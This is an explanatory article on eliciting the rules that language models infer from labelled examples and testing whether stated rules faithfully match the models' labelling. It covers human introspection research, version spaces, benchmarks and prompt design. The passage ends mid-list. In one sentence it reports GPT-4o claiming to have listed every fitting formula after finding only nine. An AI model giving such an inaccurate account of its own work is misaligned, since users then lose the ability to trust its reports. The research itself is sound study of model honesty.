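# Asking language models to state the rule behind labelled examples, and testing whether the stated rule is faithful

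## What a stated rule can and cannot tell us

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of writing, to continue a piece of text. It can also learn a new task from a few examples. Given a list of inputs with their correct outputs, it will often produce the right output for a new input. Researchers can then ask the model to state, in plain language, the rule that explains the outputs. This stated rule is short, readable and easy to get, but it may differ from whatever the model relies on when it labels new cases.

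### One small case

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset of tasks in which strings are labelled according to a rule. In one task, a string of five words is True if it contains the word "lizard" and False if it does not, so "lamp lizard rose field ox" is True and "river pig lion silk shoe" is False. A string shown with its label is a labelled example, or demonstration. The generating rule is the rule that the experimenter used to produce the labels.

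An experimenter can teach a model this task in two ways. The first is to put a few dozen labelled examples into the prompt, add one unlabelled string and let the model continue. If the model labels one new string after another correctly, it has learned the task in context. In-context learning does not change the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), so the model keeps nothing it learned once the prompt is gone. The second is fine-tuning, which is further training that does change the weights. After fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled strings, the model may be able to do the task without examples in the prompt.

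A model that has the labelled examples in its prompt can work out the rule from them when asked. If a model fine-tuned on the examples states the rule without any in its prompt, the information must have come from its weights.

### Correct, faithful to behaviour, faithful to process

Suppose the model answers, "True if the string contains the word lizard." We can ask whether that rule is correct, whether it matches the labels the model itself gives, and whether it describes how the model arrives at those labels. These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is yes when everything goes well.

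For an input *x*, let *g*(*x*) be the label under the generating rule, *m*(*x*) the label the model gives, and *s*(*x*) the label under the stated rule.

- The stated rule is a **correct rule** if *s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every possible input. The model's own labels do not come into it.
- It has **behavioural faithfulness** if *s*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) for nearly all of a wide range of new inputs, including unusual ones. Here the generating rule drops out. The share of new inputs on which the two labels coincide is the agreement.
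- It has **process faithfulness** if it describes the computation that produces *m*(*x*), and not only the pattern of the results.

Suppose that "lizard" happened to come first in every True example, and that the model learned to label a string True only when "lizard" is the first word. If the model states the rule as "contains the word lizard", perhaps because puzzles of this sort usually have rules of that sort, its answer is correct but is a poor guide to how the model labels strings. For "pig dog ox cat lizard", the stated rule gives True and the model gives False. If the model instead states the rule as "starts with the word lizard", the answer is incorrect, but it predicts the model's labels and describes the test the model applies. That makes it the more useful answer for understanding the model.

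The gap between behaviour and process is harder to see, because it does not show in the labels. A model might hold no general rule and instead go back to the examples for each new string, checking whether the string contains a word that occurs in every True example and in no False one. If "lizard" is the only such word, this procedure gives every possible string the same label as the rule "contains the word lizard". The stated rule is then correct and always agrees with the model's labels, but it leaves out how the model gets those labels, which is by comparing each string with the examples.

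Process faithfulness seems to come at different levels of detail. A person who reports "I looked for the word lizard" has not described any neurons, but nobody calls the report false. A stated rule can also be a high-level description and still be faithful, provided that the model carries out the steps the rule mentions.

A true description of the model's process can also be incomplete, and only a complete one is guaranteed to match the model's labels. Suppose the model does look for the word "lizard", but answers False whenever the string contains a digit. The rule "contains the word lizard" then correctly describes part of the process, but predicts the wrong label for every string that has both the word and a digit.

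Sherburn and colleagues use a made-up word to show that a model's labels may not reveal the rule it uses. A model could match the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" on every test input, including inputs altered to trip it up, while using the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". No test would expose the difference unless it contained "zyrpluk". They consider this unlikely, given the kinds of rule a model would learn from ordinary text, but logically possible. They therefore settle for behavioural faithfulness. They check that the model's labels follow the known rule as closely as is feasible, and they count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a sufficiently wide range of held-out inputs, both ordinary and out-of-distribution (unlike the examples shown). Under their scoring, a model that states an unexpected rule still gets credit if the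 rule fits its behaviour.

Black-box evidence comes from a model's outputs alone, while white-box evidence comes from its weights and internal activity while it does the task. Showing process faithfulness requires white-box evidence, or at least experiments more targeted than counting matching labels. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on stating rules is necessary for faithful self-explanation but not sufficient, since the stated rule might just be the most likely text to follow such a list of examples. A poor score is more informative. If tests have established that a model's labels follow a simple rule, and the model cannot state a rule that fits them, its account of itself is not faithful.

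### Why researchers ask

The most obvious reason to ask a model to state its rule is to find out what it has learned. The alternative is to trace the computation through the network's components, which Sherburn and colleagues describe as time-consuming even with partial automation. Asking for a sentence in English takes very little effort by comparison. Behavioural faithfulness is usually enough for this purpose, because someone who wants to know what the model will do with the next thousand strings doesn't need to know how it does it.

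Another reason is to catch reliance on an unintended cue. If every lizard string in the training data also happened to end in a digit, the model may have learned to look for the digit, and it would still label similar data perfectly. A stated rule that mentions digits would reveal this. But the model could label by the digit and state the lizard rule, as the experimenter hoped it would. Checking the stated rule against the generating rule would then miss the problem, because the two match. Finding it requires inputs that contain only one of the two cues, such as a lizard string with no digit at the end.

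The most ambitious reason to ask a model for its rule is to rely on its account of itself when nobody knows the answer beforehand. Sherburn and colleagues connect their work with research on honesty in language models, and want explanations that represent what the model "believes", a word they keep in quotation marks. Without an answer key, and perhaps without a practical way to test a wide range of inputs, the user has to trust that the model's explanation depends on the same thing as its labels. Success on lizard strings gives some reason for that trust, but how far it carries over to a task without a known rule is an open question.

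### The same problem in people

Psychologists studied these questions in people long before language models existed. In experiments that Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published in 1956, people worked out a hidden concept from cards showing figures that varied in a few attributes. With four attributes of three values each, a rule such as "red squares" either fixes each attribute at one of its three values or ignores it. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible rules, or 255 without the one that ignores every attribute. One positive example cuts the number to 15, because each attribute must either take the value on that card or not matter. Bruner and his colleagues studied the strategies people used to choose the next card, and how well those strategies worked as the demands on memory grew.

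*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a later version of this design, in which people learn an invented adjective, "wudsy", from sets of one to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape. "Wudsy" might mean "blue", or "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". Participants picked out the wudsy objects and saw the right answers after every set. The language models instead labelled phrases that described the objects, such as "medium blue rectangle". They fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier computer models, which build rules explicitly out of logical parts. But the language models and the earlier models appeared to infer different kinds of rule. So two systems can fit the same human learning data about equally well while using different rules.

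It is less clear whether people can say what they have learned in such tasks. In a doctoral thesis, Hislop (1970) found that how hard the stimuli were to describe affected whether people's stated rules covered all the cues they sorted by. Having people put the rule into words before or after sorting also changed how much their verbal hypotheses controlled the sorting, so asking for the rule influenced the behaviour being studied.

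Arthur Reber's experiments, which began in 1967, are the classic case of people learning something without being able to say what they learned. Reber had people study strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows in which every path spells a permitted string. Perruchet's review *Implicit Learning* (2008) reports that people could afterwards tell new permitted strings from forbidden ones at better than chance, but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar unconsciously.

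Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) argued in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* that people had consciously noticed which pairs of letters tend to occur together, and that this knowledge was enough to account for their performance. If so, the participants failed to state the generating rule because they were not using it, and they would have done better if asked about letter pairs. Similarly, a language model that labels well but cannot state the rule may lack insight into its own rule, or it may be using another rule that the experimenter has not thought of.

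*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the strongest human evidence against trusting such reports. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

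Nisbett and Wilson argue that such explanations come from people's general ideas about what plausibly causes what, not from observing their own thinking. Their most telling evidence is a study of a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Removing a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description were sure that it had increased the impact. Readers of the version without the description predicted almost the same effect without having read it. On this account, even a true report doesn't prove introspection, because a plausible theory will sometimes be right.

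The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and a stimulus that contributed to a choice need not have been its main cause. Later critics faulted the statistics in some of the related studies, and when they reanalysed one of these studies, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their own reasons. They thought it more useful to ask under what conditions people have such access than whether they have it at all. That is also a good question to ask about language models. One test, suggested by the Updike study, is to compare a model's report on itself with the guess of an outsider who has the same information.

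### How well models infer rules in late 2026

This matters mainly because models can now find rules in examples. The best-known tests of this are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet devised and the ARC Prize Foundation runs. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. People can do this without training. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten ordinary members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it.

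Machines were well behind until recently. In December 2025, the winning competition entry scored 24%, and ARC Prize (2025) reported a score of 37.6% for the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5. A year later, the top competition entry reached 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small, unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% at the benchmark's launch. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. Faisal reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached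 100%, again with a special setup.

These scores measure outputs and actions. A model passes ARC-AGI-2 by producing the right grid and ARC-AGI-3 by making good moves. Neither benchmark requires a stated rule or grades one if the model gives it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model recorded the games' mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it devised, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Those notes are probably good evidence about the games, since it would be hard to keep playing that efficiently with false ones. But the score does not show whether each move followed from the notes.

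## Choosing examples that fit only one rule

A stated rule can differ from the rule used to label the examples and still be a reasonable interpretation of them. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) gives a single labelled example with the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The task might be to list the words containing the letter T or the words with three letters. If the experimenter meant three-letter words and the model answers with the letter T, the example is at fault. Adding the input "My tea was cold" would separate the two rules, because the letter rule gives "tea" and the length rule gives "tea, was".

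Honovich and colleagues gave models five examples at a time for each of 24 simple tasks, and concluded that five usually removed the ambiguity. They also tried the same prompts on people, and in 23 of the tasks at least four out of five people described the task correctly. The exception was naming the larger of two animals, perhaps because larger animals also tend to be heavier and stronger. Trying the examples on a few people is an easy check, but it only catches ambiguities that occur to those people. Five examples can also share a feature that isn't part of the intended rule. When the task was to write plurals, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave the rule "Add 's' to the end of each word." That rule fits "cat", so the examples need a noun like "child" to rule it out.

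### The rules that remain

Computer scientists call the set of allowed rules that fit every example so far the version space. If *H* is the set of allowed rules, the version space is

*V* = {*h* in *H* : *h*(*x*) = *y* for every example with input *x* and label *y*}.

Each new example removes the rules that give it the wrong label. Identifying examples are a set that leaves exactly one rule.

A worked example can use the objects in Raymond Mooney's lecture slides (*Inductive Classification*), which vary in size (small, medium or large), colour (red, blue or green) and shape (circle, square or triangle). If rules take the same form as in Bruner's card experiments, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible rules, from "anything" to fully specified ones such as "large red square". The generating rule is "small circle".

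| Example added | Label | Rules that still fit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | All | 64 |
| Small blue circle | True | anything; small; blue; circle; small and blue; small circle; blue circle; small blue circle | 8 |
| Small green circle | True | anything; small; circle; small circle | 4 |
| Large green circle | False | small; small circle | 2 |
| Small red square | False | small circle | 1 |

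The small blue circle fits 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules, because a rule can either require the circle's value for each of the three attributes or leave that attribute unrestricted. The small green circle then removes every rule that mentions blue. The large green circle is labelled False, which removes "anything" and "circle", because both would label it True. The small red square removes "small".

If the experimenter stops after three examples, "small" is as good an answer as "small circle". A fourth example chosen at random would probably not distinguish the two rules, because they disagree on only six of the 24 objects not yet shown, the small ones that are not circles.

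Identifying "small circle" takes at least four examples, two positive and two negative. With only one positive example, the rule that describes exactly that object always fits, so the experimenter needs a second. Ruling out the rule "small" requires a negative example that is small but not a circle, and ruling out "circle" requires one that is a circle but not small. Similar reasoning shows that four well-chosen examples are enough for any of the 64 rules, provided the experimenter knows the rule in advance. Mooney points out that a learner who picks examples without knowing the rule can at best count on halving the version space each time, which would take six examples here.

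### Choosing the examples in practice

The number of examples matters less than which rules they separate. Suppose the experimenter shows all three small circles as positives and all twelve objects that are neither small nor circular as negatives. These examples cover 15 of the 27 possible objects, but "small", "circle" and "small circle" all still fit. The missing negatives are near misses, which fail the rule in only one respect. A large green circle is a near miss for "small circle", and it removed two rules in the worked case. A large red square would have removed only "anything" instead.

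More examples do help rule out coincidences that nobody thought of. If the inputs have 100 irrelevant yes-or-no properties, each as random as a coin toss, then each has a 1/32 chance of matching the labels of five examples, so about three will match all five by chance. With 16 examples, the chance that even one property matches every label is about one in 650. More examples don't help with properties that never vary. If every string in the examples has five words, no number of such strings can show whether the rule requires five words.

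Irrelevant features should therefore vary under both labels, including letter case, which is easy to miss. If all the examples are in lower case, they don't determine the label of a string containing "LIZARD", since the rule could concern the word or the exact characters. The experimenter can include such a string among the examples or accept either answer. The ArticulateRules tests include altered inputs of this kind to check a model's labels.

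The balance and order of the labels affect language models, even though they make no difference to the version space. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that models tend to favour the most frequent label in the examples and the labels near the end. Random sampling produces a severe imbalance when the rule is narrow. Only three of the 27 objects are small circles, so a random sample would be about 89% False. The usual remedy is to show equal numbers of each label in shuffled order.

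Labels and names can also reveal the rule. A model that sees "positive" and "negative" beside film reviews hardly needs the reviews to guess the rule, so neutral labels such as 0 and 1 better test what it learned from the examples. Familiar subject matter creates the same problem, because a model can state that all cats are mammals without having worked it out from the prompt. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, avoid this by using invented category names in their puzzles, such as "wumpus", so that the model has no facts to recall that could settle the puzzle. This makes the task less like ordinary use, and they do not claim that success on it carries over to real problems.

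### Why an odd rule always survives

The four examples identify "small circle" only if the rule must be one of the 64 allowed. If a rule may label each of the 27 objects in any way, there are 2²⁷ rules, or about 134 million. Four examples fix four labels and leave 2²³ rules, or about 8.4 million. Exactly half of these label any given unseen object True and half label it False, so the examples alone provide no reason to expect one label over the other. As the online textbook artint.info explains, whatever the examples are, one remaining rule accepts every unseen object and another rejects every unseen object.

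With 27 objects, an experimenter could show them all, but the number of possible strings of text is unlimited. Given any finite list of labelled strings, anyone can build a rival rule by taking the intended one and reversing its label for a single string that is not on the list. Adding that string to the list rules out this rival, but the same method then produces another from a string still missing. The rule about "lizard" or "zyrpluk" in the previous section is a rival of this sort.

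Restricting the allowed rules solves this for the experimenter, who can list the rules, check by computer that only one fits, and treat any other answer as an error. But it doesn't help a model that hasn't been told about the restriction. In the worked case, "small and not a square" fits all four examples and is an ordinary rule, but it isn't one of the 64. To call it wrong, the experimenter has to either tell the model what form the rule takes (at most one size, one colour and one shape) or add a small triangle labelled False. Describing the form gives away part of the answer, but it's usually worth doing when the stated rule will be marked.

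Without a stated restriction, the experimenter relies on the model to prefer the simplest rule that fits. This is a reasonable hope, but which rule is simplest depends on the language used to express it, as the same textbook shows in a section on the limits of learning (artint.info's *Limitations*). In ordinary English, "blue or small, but not both" is more complicated than "blue". In a language where "wudsy" means "blue or small, but not both", each rule takes one word.

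### Which rule models prefer

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave a model examples that fit two rules, to see which one it would follow. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on the sentiment or on the subject. Each prompt had 16 examples, eight per label, in random order. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 texts for which the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews, and measured how often its labels followed each rule.

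They tested two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time. Both were much more likely to label texts by sentiment than by alternatives such as length or final punctuation. On questions about pairs of texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the original version tended to use shallow cues like shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use meaning. Neither showed a clear tendency to use the toxicity of a comment over, for instance, the religion it mentioned, or the reverse.

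A model's strong preference for one rule could persist despite evidence against it. For the instruction-trained version, Si and colleagues replaced half the examples with ones that fitted only the less natural rule. In principle, a single such example rules out the alternative. Averaged over all the tasks, the share of the model's labels that followed the less natural rule rose from 30.5% to 51.6%, about what guessing would give. Changing the label words sometimes had a much larger effect. When the rule was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the categories raised the share from 28.7% to 95.5% for the same texts. These are old models, and the study looked at their labels without asking them to state the rule. But it shows that a model may fail to use a rule even when the examples logically identify it.

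In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built puzzles for which a computer can list every hypothesis that fits, and had seven models propose as many different hypotheses as the list contained. In the hardest logic puzzles, the models had to write formulas relating a trait in two parents to the trait in their offspring. Between 96% and 100% of the valid formulas they produced had three or fewer logical operators. GPT-5 did best, finding 68% of these simpler formulas. No model recovered any of the formulas with four or five operators.

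This is good evidence that models favour short formulas, but weaker evidence that they overlook rules. Chen and colleagues count two formulas as different unless a few basic steps, such as swapping the order of terms, turn one into the other. With two yes-or-no inputs, there are only 16 ways to label all the cases. At most eight of these fit any single observation, yet in one puzzle 40 formulas fit one observation. Many of the 40 must therefore give the same labels as another formula in every case, so a model can leave out the longer versions without missing a correct rule.

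The preference also depends on the puzzle. In another task, models proposed diagrams of which things cause which. With six things to connect, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found nearly all of the diagrams that fitted, simple or complex. On larger problems with 160 valid diagrams, all three gave only valid answers, but found between 58% and 72% of them because they kept repeating themselves. So if a model is asked for every rule that fits and lists only one, that doesn't prove the examples are unambiguous. In the puzzle with 40 formulas, GPT-4o stopped after finding nine and claimed to have covered them all.

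Sun and Saparov found that models can also miss the simplest explanation. Their puzzles give the model part of a family tree of invented categories and some observations, and the model must propose the missing facts. In an illustration with real animals, the best answer includes "all rodents are mammals". A model might instead say that all rats are mammals and all squirrels are mammals, which explains the same observations with two statements instead of one. To score an answer, the researchers count how many times each statement helps to explain an observation, take the average, and divide it by the best answer's average. In the illustration, the best answer has three statements that each help three times. A more complicated answer has five statements that help twice on average, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

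GPT-5.4 and o3, the strongest models tested, often explained every observation in the smaller puzzles but gave the simplest explanation notably less often, and this gap widened as the tree grew. The models' common errors included repeating an observation as a hypothesis and reversing a relation, as in "all mammals are cats". These results seem to conflict with *HypoSpace*, where models favoured short formulas. Both findings could arise because models choose the pattern that is easiest to find. In the logic puzzles that is a short formula, but in the family trees it is a narrow statement about rats, and the simpler explanation requires looking one level up the tree. Neither study tests this explanation or includes the models of late 2026.

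### Wrong labels and misleading evidence

Suppose the experimenter in the worked case mislabels the small green circle as False. The rule must then include the small blue circle and exclude the small green one, so it has to mention blue. Four rules fit all four examples: "blue", "small and blue", "blue circle" and "small blue circle". All four are wrong, but a model that states one has interpreted the examples correctly. If the experimenter then adds a small red circle correctly labelled True, no candidate rule fits all five examples. When labels come from people rather than a program, it is worth checking them before concluding that a strange rule is the model's error.

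A learner that expects errors can lower its confidence in a rule without discarding it. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to model how children solve a puzzle with keys that sometimes stick. Suppose the right key opens a box with probability *ρ* and a wrong key never does. If a key opens the box, the learner eliminates every rule that predicted it wouldn't. If the key fails, the learner multiplies the weight of each rule that predicted it would work by 1 − *ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.8, one failure cuts a rule's weight to a fifth and two failures cut it to a twenty-fifth. With *ρ* = 1, a single failure eliminates the rule, as in a version space.

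The puzzle has five coloured boxes and 13 keys. Each box opens with the key whose number equals the number of shapes on the box, but a teacher tells children that keys open boxes of the same colour, and demonstrates with a red key and a red box. The red key has the number 1 and the red box has one shape, so the demonstration fits both rules. The pink box has two shapes and opens with a grey key, so a demonstration with it would fit only the number rule. Of 100 children aged seven to ten, 66% opened all the boxes within five minutes, but only 15% went on to apply the number rule to new boxes.

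Qin and colleagues also gave the puzzle to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models wrote each hypothesis as a short program that predicts whether a given key opens a given box. A separate algorithm chose which key to try next and had the model revise its hypotheses based on the results. All the models began with the colour rule, which the prompt supplied as a starting hypothesis. By contrast, 21 of the children ignored the lesson on their first try. In one run with unreliable keys, GPT-5.2 had switched from the colour rule to the number rule by the 14th attempt. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the number rule, even with reliable keys and a full description of every box.

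When a model opened all the boxes without finding the rule, its final hypothesis typically gave different reasons for different boxes. Such a hypothesis fits the results so far but is of little use for a new box. The models' other guesses were mostly about colour, shape or number. The models never proposed anything like "the rule changes after ten attempts", which the evidence might also have allowed. Considering so few kinds of rule made the search efficient here because the true rule was fairly simple, but it would presumably be a handicap with a stranger rule. The models may also have had some help from memory, since a psychology journal published a description of the puzzle in 2024, although they tried the more obvious rules first.

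## Wording the request and searching for a better rule

Honovich and colleagues worded the request as a short story, in a task they called instruction induction. They opened the prompt with "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs." They then explained that the friend had written an output for each input, listed the five pairs, and ended with "The instruction was" for the model to complete. This format suits a language model, which learned by continuing text, because it turns a question about a rule into a text with an obvious continuation.

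The 24 tasks included giving the second letter of a word, making a sentence passive, translating a word, adding two numbers and judging whether a film review was positive. For each task, the researchers built 100 prompts from randomly drawn pairs and collected one answer to each. They measured execution accuracy, which is how often a model produces the right output from the stated rule alone. InstructGPT's rules scored 43.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 66.4 for rules that people wrote from the same kind of prompt. The original GPT-3, which was as large but had no training in following instructions, scored 6.5. None of the smaller models scored above 8.8.

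GPT-3's score is only weak evidence that it couldn't find the rules. Its most common answers were phrases like "The friend's output was:", which continue the story without stating any rule, and it might have done better with a different wording. InstructGPT did state rules, but some were wrong. When the task was to make a sentence passive, 98% of its answers were instructions to swap the subject and the object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". When the task was to give a word's opposite, 60% of its answers were "Reverse the input", and the model carrying out the rule spelled the word backwards. Honovich and colleagues point out that InstructGPT failed to state some rules for tasks it could do from examples.

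The scores also had some odd causes. The model carrying out the rule about adding an "s" still turned "life" into "lives", though it was given only that rule. On the passive task, GPT-3 outscored InstructGPT with the phrase "The friend wrote the following output:", which apparently led the model that read it to rephrase the sentence in the passive.

Newer models are much better at stating simple rules. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, Jin, Zhang and colleagues showed eight models transcripts of chess, poker, a dice game and blackjack. Most of the models stated the ordinary rules correctly more than 90% of the time. But the models could have known those rules already, and they did much worse on rules the researchers had invented.

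### The form of the answer

A model asked to state the rule in its own words can name one that nobody foresaw, including one based on an unintended cue, but it can also be vague. In one puzzle with coloured grids, GPT-4 proposed to take the shapes and "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern". That is hard to mark as right or wrong because it doesn't say what the pattern is.

Offering the model a list of rules to choose from makes marking easy, but the list gives away part of the answer. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A model can also check each option against the examples and pick the one that fits, even if it would never have thought of that rule. If the rule it relies on isn't on the list, it has to choose something else. The wrong options should therefore include the likely rivals, such as "small" and "circle" when the rule is "small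 circle". A "none of these" option would help too.

A template falls in between. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Without further constraints, the model tended to make two claims at once, for example that one group was more positive while the other was ungrammatical. The researchers therefore stopped the answer at the first comma or full stop and barred words like "group", so that each answer was a single claim they could check against a single text. But the true rule may not fit the template. For example, "blue or small, but not both" cannot fill the gap in "Return the ___ of the inputs".

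Program code is the most exact form of a rule, since a computer can run it on any input of the right kind. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of using GPT-4 on puzzles with a hidden transformation. The model gave the new output directly, wrote a program from the examples, or first described the rule in words and then turned that description into a program. The puzzles involved coloured grids from the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a one-dimensional version of those grids, and operations on lists of numbers.

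| Puzzles | Output directly | Program only | Words, then program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC grids | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| One-dimensional ARC | 39.6% | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| Number lists | 31% | 59% | 69% |

Most of the gain on the last two sets came from code, but describing the rule in words first helped on all three. Wang and colleagues suggest that a sentence picks out the features that matter, while the details of a program can distract the model. Describing the rule in words helped little without code. When GPT-4 itself applied a worded rule to the grids, it solved 19%, even if a person had written the rule. On a fourth set, which asked for programs to edit strings, the model scored 94.3% with or without the sentence.

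The translation into code can go wrong too. One person's description of a puzzle mentioned a "color pattern", which GPT-4 misread, so it wrote a program that used the wrong part of the grid. GPT-4's own description mentioned a "3x3 colored square" and led to a correct program. When a program fails on an example, the method shows GPT-4 the failure, asks for a revision and tests the revised program's outputs, but it doesn't check whether the program still does what the sentence says. So an experimenter who wants to know which rule the model stated should keep the sentence and the program separately.

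Many rules, such as "the review is sarcastic", can't be written as a short program without calling another language model. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) therefore represents rules as a mixture of natural language and code, and updates the probability of each rule as evidence comes in. This model explained people's behaviour best across several tasks that involved inferring a rule or choosing what to test. Although the result concerns people, it suggests that experimenters need not require every rule to take the same form.

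### Reasoning before the answer

The experimenter also has to decide whether the model should write out its reasoning before it states the rule. This usually helps with mathematics, but Jin and colleagues found that it made models worse at working out their invented rules. In one version of chess, for instance, a piece could move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models saw a transcript, typically of 10 to 12 moves, and had to say how each piece moved. The researchers built 225 such transcripts, each with four ordinary and four invented rules.

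Four of the eight models were built to reason at length. On the first invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25%. The gap appeared in all four games. In a poker example, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. GPT-4o suggested that a pattern based on primes could win, but o3 reasoned for over two minutes and decided that the hand with more distinct ranks wins.

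The researchers read through the failed reasoning and attributed 40% to 61% of the errors, depending on the game and model, to forced arithmetic. The models treated things like card suits and chess pieces as numbers and looked for sums. Other errors came from generalising too soon or inventing a constraint that nothing in the transcript supported.

Jin and colleagues explain how such errors spread with a simple model, in which reasoning moves a belief towards the truth in steps. If *e* is the error in the belief, then after each step

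*e*(new) = (1 − *γα*) *e*(old) − *γε*.

Here *γ* is how far the belief shifts at each step, *α* is how well the model's current sub-question bears on the problem, and *ε* is a random error in answering it. With *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 1, each step halves the old error and adds half of *ε*. If the sub-question is misleading, with *α* = −0.2 and the same *γ*, the old error grows by 10% at each step.

They conclude that there is a best length of reasoning, after which the error rises again. The equation alone doesn't imply this. If *α*, *γ* and the typical size of *ε* stay the same, the expected squared error either keeps falling or keeps rising as steps are added. For it to fall and then rise, something must change along the way, such as the sub-questions getting worse.

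The remedies they tried are more useful in practice. They had the models list the relevant objects, propose candidate rules and check them against cases. They also supplied worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and limited the output to 1,000 tokens (word fragments). In chess and the dice game, guided reasoning raised accuracy on several invented rules by 20–40%. With all these measures combined, the reasoning models beat the others in most games. So the problem seems to be unguided reasoning more than reasoning itself.

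The comparison calls for caution, partly because the paired models differed in more than reasoning. For example, the version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, also judged whether each stated rule matched the true one. Finally, the models date from early 2025 or before. GPT-6 Astra did best on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept its hidden reasoning between steps, so long reasoning doesn't prevent a current model from working out hidden rules well enough to play by them.

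### Training a model to state rules from images

A request can only use abilities the model already has, and small models may not have many. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used puzzles whose examples include pictures. One kind shows numbers with a hidden arithmetic operation between them, and another pairs pictures with nonsense words. A picture alone doesn't determine the answer, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

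They started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that accepts images. To make training material, they replaced the pictures with captions and had a larger text model reason its way to a rule and an answer. They kept the reasoning only if the answer was correct and another model judged that the rule matched the intended one. After fine-tuning the small model on this material, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This stage rewarded a correct answer in the right format, regardless of the rule the model stated.

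Average accuracy on eight sets of puzzles rose from 49.71% to 72.28%. The researchers had left out sets that the original model could already solve well, so the gain on image puzzles in general would probably be smaller. Reinforcement learning alone, with a prompt to think before answering, reached 68.17%, so about four-fifths of the improvement came without any training on approved rules. Li and colleagues also compared four models and found that the ones that stated better rules gave better answers. This fits their view that finding the rule leads to the right answer, but a generally stronger model would also do better at both.

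Without extra training, the original model scored 40.33% on TrueMICL, the source of three of the sets, when prompted to state the rule and then apply it, compared with about 33% when it answered directly. On VL-ICL, which supplied the other five, the same prompt lowered its score from about 60% to 40.30%. Asking a small model for a rule before its answer may therefore make it worse at the labelling an experimenter wants to study.

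### Proposing many rules and testing them

A model may state a better rule if it is asked more than once. In the ARC experiment, GPT-4 wrote 64 descriptions of each puzzle, and people found at least one correct description for 49 of the 100 puzzles. The prompt affects how varied the proposed rules are. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that adding examples to the prompt tends to make hypotheses correct more often but less novel.

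With many candidates, the experimenter needs a way to choose. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer, which treats this as an optimisation problem. For a rule *r* and labelled examples (*x*, *y*), the score is

*f*(*r*) = the share of examples for which the model, given *r* and *x*, outputs *y*.

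The aim is to find the rule with the highest score. The search goes as follows:

1. Show a model a few labelled examples and collect many candidate rules, 50 by default. The prompt can be the story about the friend, or a text with a gap where the instruction should be.
2. Draw a random batch of labelled examples.
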